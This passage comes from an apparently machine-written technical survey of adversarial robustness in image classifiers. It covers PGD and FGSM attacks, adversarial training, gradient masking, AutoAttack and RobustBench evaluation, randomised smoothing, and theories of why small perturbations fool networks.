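The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. An L-infinity constraint lets each pixel change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which would be the best attack if the loss were linear.

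A network's loss is not linear, and the gradient at x may be a poor guide a little further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here Π projects the result onto the nearest allowed image. For an L-infinity budget, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from several random starts.

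An image has two pixels, x = (0.8, 0.4), and a linear classifier's score gap between the true class and the other class is g(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂. The gap is 0.4, so the prediction is correct. With the loss log(1 + e^(−g)), the gradient is −s(2, −3), where s = 1/(1 + e^g) is about 0.40 at the start. Its signs are (−1, +1), so the attacker should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. Two steps of PGD with ε = 0.1, α = 0.07 and no random start go as follows.

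| | Pixels | Score gap g | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| After step 1 | (0.73, 0.47) | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Step 2, before clipping | (0.66, 0.54) | −0.30 | 0.85 |
| Step 2, after clipping | (0.70, 0.50) | −0.10 | 0.74 |

The classifier is still right after the first step but wrong after the second. FGSM would have reached the same point in one step, because the gradient of a linear classifier always has the same signs. The distance to the decision boundary also depends on the norm. It is 0.4/5 = 0.08 in the L-infinity norm but 0.4/√13 ≈ 0.11 in the L2 norm, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 would fail.

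Against deep networks, attacks with more steps are noticeably stronger. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Seven-step perturbations transferred from other networks lowered its accuracy less. It was 64.2% when the perturbations were computed on an independently trained copy and 86.0% when they were computed on a copy trained only on clean images. Transferred perturbations are therefore a rather easy test of robustness.

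Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses at those points were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each training image:

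$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

For each batch, the algorithm runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as in normal training. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, a step against the gradient at the worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Deep networks violate the theorem's assumptions, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still observed that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training. The attack used in training must be strong enough. When they trained with FGSM at a large budget, the network overfitted to FGSM's narrow range of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD.

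TRADES, a method by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts by splitting robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean images. The other is the boundary error, the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The training objective has one term for each:

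$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The second term penalises instability by comparing the network's output on the perturbed image x′ with its output on the clean one. It resembles the consistency penalty in AugMix, except that x′ is the worst perturbation found, not a random alteration. The term does not use labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. Its weight is 1/λ, so a smaller λ puts more emphasis on stability.

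Zhang, Xing and colleagues varied this weight for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight of the stability penalty (1/λ) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about four points and raises accuracy under attack by 18. Going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy under attack by one. On MNIST the trade-off almost disappears, probably because the task is easier, and clean accuracy stays above 99% throughout.

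Both methods also require much more computation than normal training. With seven PGD steps, each update takes roughly eight forward and backward passes instead of one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than normal training, although they point to newer algorithms that remove most of the extra computation.

The loss of clean accuracy has been harder to remove. Mądry and colleagues' wide ResNet classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it is unavoidable for a data distribution they constructed, but this does not settle the question for photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with normally trained ones, finds that the newest robust networks come closer to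 normal clean accuracy than early ones. The gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

### How a failed attack looks like a robust network

Attacks often miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking, in which the network's gradients give an attacker no useful direction. For example, multiplying both scores of the two-pixel classifier by 1,000 leaves its predictions and margins unchanged, but the gap between the scores at the start is now 400. The factor s in the gradient is then about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which rounds to zero in single precision. As a result, PGD started from the original image never moves, and the classifier appears perfectly robust.

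Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. An improved version of PGD using the standard cross-entropy loss only reduced its accuracy to 79.7%, but other attacks with the same budget reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before running PGD made the attack far more effective.

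The same problem could bias comparisons between network sizes. A large network may fit its training images with bigger score gaps than a small one. PGD on the cross-entropy loss could then fail more often on the large network, making it look more robust than it is.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences whose design makes gradients useless. They found three causes and a way around each:

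- Some defences contain a step that has no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image first. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces that step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the filter changes the image only slightly, the replacement can be the identity function.
- Some defences transform the image at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradients over many random draws.
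- Some defences run an optimisation loop before classifying the image. The gradient through so many repeated computations vanishes or explodes, so the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables and avoids differentiating through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on useless gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defences' designers had chosen. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on useless gradients, and the attacks did not disprove its claims.

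They also listed signs that an attack is failing: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack does not find. Two other signs are that allowing larger perturbations does not make the attack more successful, and that allowing unlimited perturbations does not make it succeed on every image.

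By 2020, most designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built for a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They had chosen the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate what share of published defences fail. They needed no new techniques, because the designers had used known ones badly in the original tests.

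One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is valid only in a tiny region. The designers had run attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarting them from new points, and reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this defence. Tramèr and colleagues ran an attack of 100 steps, averaging the gradient at each step over 20,000 random points around the image. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves without the defence. Another defence applied log(exp(z)) to its scores, which is mathematically equivalent to leaving them unchanged but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this function broke the defence.

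The choice of loss can also make an attack fail. Tramèr and colleagues found that some tests maximised a loss that was not a good proxy for misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser could have ended at a correctly classified image. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need tuning for each defence.

### AutoAttack, RobustBench and attack diagnostics

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack automates as much as it can. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

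- **APGD with cross-entropy loss** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss, then continues from the best point found so far.
- **APGD with a ratio loss** uses the same search but a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It aims in turn at nine wrong classes.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It also aims at nine wrong classes.
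- **Square Attack** is a black-box method. It makes random changes, keeps those that help and uses no gradients, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image.

The ratio loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is in its basic form

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z holds the class scores and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, it equals −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so that kind of masking no longer works. (Chen and colleagues describe the first component as using the Carlini-Wagner loss, the plain difference between the scores, but Croce and Hein specify cross-entropy.)

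Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 points. It was more than ten points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. On one network with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.5%, while APGD with the ratio loss reduced it to zero. A test that relies on a single attack can therefore overstate robust accuracy by almost 90 points.

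Adversarial training held up much better. On CIFAR-10, at perturbation budgets of about 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' published network had 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, down from a reported 47.0%, and TRADES had 53.1%, down from 56.4%. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD was therefore roughly right for their own network, but it does not extend to networks with masked gradients.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench uses it to rank published networks. To keep the results reliable, it accepts only networks whose gradients are generally nonzero, whose output involves no randomness, and which don't run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. New entries also need a public paper and must come with the trained weights, or the leaderboard marks them as unverified. The perturbation budgets are fixed at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2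 norm for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 in the L-infinity norm for ImageNet. If another attack achieves a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows that figure as well.

Even so, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. A network with the k-winners-take-all defence had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack, a black-box method, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, since it should not add much if the gradients are informative.

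*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) provides a more general check that monitors the running attack for six known problems.

| Problem | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the faulty step with a smooth one when computing gradients |
| Noisy gradients | The loss varies by at least 10% among points extremely close to the image | Average over random draws |
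| The software discards a success | An earlier step fooled the network but the final one does not | Return the best point, not the last |
| The attack stopped too soon | The best loss is still changing noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The perturbation fools a simplified copy but not the real network | Attack the complete defence |
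| The attack is stuck in a flat region | It fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The third problem affected PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries at the time. Pintor and colleagues check for unusable and noisy gradients on a few images before running the full attack, then check the other indicators and repeat the attack where necessary. They tested several networks, including six from a widely used robustness benchmark, and their indicators suggested that the robustness claims for these six might be unreliable. They stress that finding no problems with the indicators only rules out known failures, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

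*VanillaBench* describes RobustBench, with AutoAttack, as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness in 2026. It adds the normally trained reference networks that RobustBench lacks, to show how much clean accuracy each robust network loses. For research on network size, Chen and colleagues' method is more thorough than using AutoAttack alone. They run PGD at increasing budgets, repeat the comparison with AutoAttack and use Pintor and colleagues' indicators to check whether the attacks worked.

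### When a perturbation should change the label

All these tests depend on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's true class. If a perturbation turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, the correct answer becomes "8", but the model is still scored against the label "3".

Mądry and colleagues give an extreme case in which an attacker can turn every image into the same grey one. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within an L-infinity distance of 0.5 from every possible image. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so on a test set with ten equally common classes, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10% at a perturbation budget of 0.5. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which can only mean that the attack had failed.

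Less extreme budgets can also be too large. Switching a pixel between black and white changes its value by 1, so switching 20 pixels of an MNIST digit gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of √20 ≈ 4.47, which can be enough to add or remove a short stroke. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network stayed quite accurate at an L2 budget of 4.5, but noted that perturbations of this size could confuse people too. Some of that accuracy may therefore come from the network giving the original label even when the perturbation has changed the digit.

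Zhang, Xing and colleagues constructed an example in which a perfect classifier has the worst possible robust error. Each "image" is a single number between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between intervals of width ε. The perfect classifier makes no errors on clean data, but every input lies within ε of an interval with the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so it is more robust by the standard definition.

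Comparing the network's prediction instead with the true class of the perturbed image would require a person to label every perturbed image. Benchmarks avoid this by keeping ε so small that the class should not change. This is why Croce and colleagues use budgets established in earlier research, and why robust accuracies at different budgets do not measure the same thing.

A small norm ball (the set of all perturbations within the budget) leaves out many changes people would hardly notice. Shifting an MNIST digit by one pixel can turn black pixels white along its edges, which gives an L-infinity norm of 1, far above any budget in use. Rotations, colour changes and stickers covering a small part of the image also usually fall outside the ball. Athalye and colleagues add that training only on L-infinity perturbations gives limited robustness under other norms. Croce and colleagues call robustness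 within a norm ball necessary but not sufficient.

Adversarial robustness overlaps somewhat with robustness to corruptions. Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks, particularly those trained with L2 budgets, tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than normally trained ones. However, they averaged plain accuracy, and when Yin and colleagues measured mCE, their adversarially trained network did worse than their normally trained one.

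## Why tiny perturbations work and how they relate to random noise

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why tiny perturbations fool networks, and whether robustness to corruptions and robustness to adversarial perturbations should go together depends on which explanations are right. Networks may behave almost linearly in a high-dimensional space. Adversarial examples may just be the nearest of the errors that a network also makes under random noise. Networks may rely on real patterns that people cannot see, or they may pack more features into a layer than it has neurons. More than one of these explanations can be true.

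### Linearity in many dimensions

Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite. Take a linear classifier whose score gap is w·x plus a constant, and suppose that it classifies x correctly, so the gap is positive. A perturbation δ changes the gap by w·δ. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the most damaging choice moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the gap by

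$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\bar w\,d,$$

where w̄ is the average size of a weight. Each pixel contributes very little, but all the contributions have the same sign, so the total grows in proportion to d.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the gap changes by zero on average, and the typical size of the change is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \varepsilon\,\bar w\,\sqrt d$$

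when the weights are similar in size. With w̄ = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, the aligned changes shift the gap by 0.96 and the random ones by about 0.017. The ratio between the two is √d. It is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, where d = 150,528.

The argument also holds only if deep networks are roughly linear near an image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose near-linear components because they are easier to train. Their evidence is that FGSM, which treats the loss as linear, works very well. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, to 89.4%. Maxout networks trained on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM, depending on the type of noise. Training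 on FGSM perturbations lowered the error to 17.9%.

High dimension explains why a chosen direction does far more damage than a random one, but not why the decision boundary is so close. Suppose we double the height and width of an image by repeating each pixel, and a linear classifier gives every copy the original weight. An aligned perturbation of the same size per pixel now has four times the effect, but w·x is also four times as large. If the bias scales by the same factor, the L-infinity margin doesn't change. For the boundary to be close, the classifier must also put a lot of weight on directions that add little to its score on clean images.

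Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, worked out when this happens for linear classifiers. They compare the trained weights ŵ with the weights of the true rule, and they count only perturbations that leave the true rule's score unchanged. With an L2 budget, such a perturbation can flip the prediction if and only if

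$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\| \ge |\hat w\cdot x|,$$

where ŵ⊥ is the part of ŵ at right angles to the true weights. A classifier whose weights point in exactly the right direction has no such perturbations, but a small misalignment matters more as d grows. Take Gaussian inputs of length about 1, a correlation of 0.9 between the trained and true weights, and a random remaining error. For ε = 0.01, their formula implies that an attack exists for about 19% of inputs at d = 3,072 and about 91% at d = 150,528. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so these percentages should not be taken as estimates for photographs. Vilucchio and colleagues also find that over-parameterisation can help or hurt, depending on the error measure and on how over-parameterised the model is.

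### Errors under random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the √d ratio to non-linear classifiers. They proved that if the boundary between each pair of classes curves only slightly, random noise has to be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a prediction. They also found that the ratio is about √(d/k) for an attacker restricted to a random k-dimensional subspace. With a random 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum length.

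Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four networks, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, using subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. The average perturbation was always within 10% of the predicted length. They also built a perturbation from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Adding it to a photograph changed the predicted class, although the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

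Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to ask how close the boundary should be, given how often a network errs under noise. Suppose that the boundary near a correctly classified image is flat and lies at distance D, so that the misclassified images fill a half-space. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only movement straight towards the boundary matters, and this is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the value of d. The network errs when that movement exceeds D, so its error rate μ is

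$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D = -\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise vector is much longer, with a length of about σ√d, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for an ImageNet image with d = 150,528. In the ImageNet case, 99% of random perturbations of length 39 leave the classification correct, yet a perturbation about 170 times shorter can reach the boundary. Spread evenly over the image, this shorter perturbation would change each value by about 0.15 of one brightness step.

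The distance D to the boundary grows very slowly as the error rate under noise falls. If the network misclassified one noisy image in a million instead of one in a hundred, D would only double, to 0.48. Such low error rates are also hard to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15, which correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

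They then tested the half-space formula on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicted, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noise. Adversarial examples were therefore about as close to the original images as they would be for a linear classifier with the same error rate under noise.

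The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. If a network errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, errors are furthest from the noisy copies when they fill a half-space. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the clean image could in principle lie further from any error.

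Real boundaries differ from a half-space in several ways. Fawzi and colleagues saw sharp bends where the boundaries of different classes meet. In an example from Ford and colleagues, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula put the poodle region at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found it at 0.189, but an attack that could target any class found an error at only 0.024. In their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, errors tended to be further away than the formula predicted.

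Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network departs from the formula much more. It resists small L-infinity perturbations, apparently by learning to round pixels to black or white, but it performs poorly under noise. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a normally trained network. Under 20% pepper noise, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the normally trained network.

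Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a controlled but highly non-linear image task and approximated training on infinite data. Ordinary test errors lay close to the true class boundary and were also harder for people to classify, whereas adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Adversarial examples are therefore not simply the nearest ordinary test errors. This seems to count against the noise explanation, but Ford and colleagues' claim is about errors on noisy images, which clean test images need not reveal. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only perturbations that produced images the task could generate, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, which fits the noise explanation rather well.

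The noise explanation has a more serious gap. It links errors under random noise to errors under adversarial perturbations, but does not explain why a network that is nearly perfect on clean images makes either kind of error.

### Randomised smoothing

The link between noise and distance can also provide a guarantee. Randomised smoothing replaces a network f with a new classifier g, which returns the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f predicts the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

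$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the prediction of g. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the network were right on 99% of noisy copies and gave the runner-up on the other 1%, the radius would be 1.16.

With two classes, this is the half-space formula again, with μ = 1 − p_A. The proof shows that, of all networks with probability p_A at x, the one whose probability falls most when the image moves by δ is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. The guarantee is computed for this worst case, so it holds whatever the shape of the real boundary. It can't be improved without knowing more about f than the two probabilities.

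Unlike most certified methods, this one works for networks of any size, because it only needs f's predictions. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm estimates them by running f on many noisy copies of the input. The guarantee therefore holds with a chosen level of confidence. Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

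| Noise level σ | L2 radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44 | 12 |

More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the image, which lowers clean accuracy. The guarantees are also weak against L-infinity attacks, because a perturbation at RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 can have an L2 norm of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. The guarantees apply only to g, so the original network f may still have adversarial examples very close to the image.

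### Predictive features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the decision boundary lies close to the images because they contain patterns that really do predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Normal training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, so the network learns these too.

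For two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature.

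Suppose that one pixel averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second pixel averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the first pixel gives the right class 84% of the time, and the sign of the second 98%. The most accurate linear classifier therefore gives the second pixel 40 times as much weight. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.2 can reduce the second pixel's accuracy to 2%, and the first pixel's only to 79%.

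To test whether networks use such features in real images, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a different label, such as cat.
2. Add a small adversarial perturbation that makes a normally trained network predict "cat". To a person, the image still shows a dog.
3. Store the image with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
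4. Train a new network from scratch on these images, then test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog a cat. The second version is harsher because a network that learned the visible shapes would call every real dog a cat.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy (%) |
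|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The new networks were trained on labels that looked wrong to people, yet what they learned worked on ordinary images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the class.

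Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite kind of dataset. They altered images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network predicted the label. A network trained normally on these images had good robust accuracy on the original test set. When they built the dataset from a normally trained network instead, the network trained on it had almost no robustness. This also suggests that linearity is not the full explanation, since only the data changed between the two experiments, while the type of network and the training method stayed the same.

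The explanation also accounts for transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. Architectures that did better on ordinary test images after this training were also fooled more often, when trained normally, by perturbations computed on a ResNet-50.

The experiments do not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make normal training unsafe. They also cite Goh, who found that visible features leaking into the perturbations could account for a little of the accuracy in the random-label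 version. Leakage cannot explain the accuracy in the fixed-rule version, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

In Kindermans and Staats' task, most adversarial examples disappeared when the attacker was restricted to images that the task could generate. A direction in which the data never vary cannot help predict a label, so a network's sensitivity to it looks more like an accident of training than a useful feature.

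### Superposition

The fourth explanation concerns how a network stores features. Researchers who study networks' inner workings often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

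Overlapping features interfere with each other. If a feature at strength 0.1 overlaps with another by 0.05, it adds 0.005 to the other's value. The network can suppress a signal this small by subtracting a fixed threshold, say 0.1. But an attacker who slightly activates 100 such features at once adds 0.5, well over the threshold. As in the linearity argument, the small contributions add up because the attacker gives them all the same sign, and the attacker can repeat this in every layer.

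Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks pack more features into each unit when features are rarer, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with perturbations 10% as long as an average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In the networks they compared closely, it roughly halved the average overlap between features.

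Nobody can measure or control superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the layer values of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoders' features. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but barely changed under FGSM (128).

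The ResNet-18 results do not show whether reduced overlap caused the robustness. Adversarial training may have made the networks robust by reducing overlap, or it may equally have taught them to ignore non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues' explanation implies, and so left fewer features to store. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they rely on indirect measures and cannot say how much superposition contributes in real networks. If it matters, a wider layer could reduce the overlap, unless training fills the extra room with more features. Gorton and Lewis did not vary the width, so their experiments do not settle this.

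### Whether the two kinds of robustness improve together

If noise and adversarial perturbations cross the same decision boundary, moving it further from the images should help with both. Ford and colleagues compared normal training, adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Normal | Adversarial | Gaussian noise |
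|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
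| Average of all 15 tested | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training helps a great deal with noise, glass blur, pixelation and compression. It makes little difference to snow or motion blur and clearly hurts accuracy under fog and low contrast. At the highest severity, it lowers accuracy under low contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. This is the same trade-off between high and low frequencies that Yin and colleagues found.

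Whether adversarial training helps overall again depends on the measure. It raises average accuracy by 4.6 points, but the mCE calculated from the same figures is about 114, worse than the 100 assigned to the normally trained network as the reference. Fog and contrast account for the worse mCE, as in Yin and colleagues' results.

Accuracy gains on noisy images can also be fragile. Ford and colleagues found that training an Inception network on ImageNet with Gaussian noise raised its accuracy under that noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when they added the noise directly to the test images. On the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same noise but are saved as JPEGs, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%, because compression artefacts that people can hardly see removed most of the improvement.

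Training on noise gives some adversarial robustness, but less than adversarial training does. Ford and colleagues measured a moderate improvement on small perturbations, while Goodfellow and colleagues' noise-trained MNIST networks gained almost no robustness. The half-space formula suggests why the MNIST test was much harder. Random changes of ±0.25 per pixel have a standard deviation of 0.25, so a network that misclassified only one noisy digit in a million would have its decision boundary about 1.2 from the original digit. FGSM with the same limit per pixel moves the digit by 0.25 × √784 = 7, in a direction chosen to cross that boundary.

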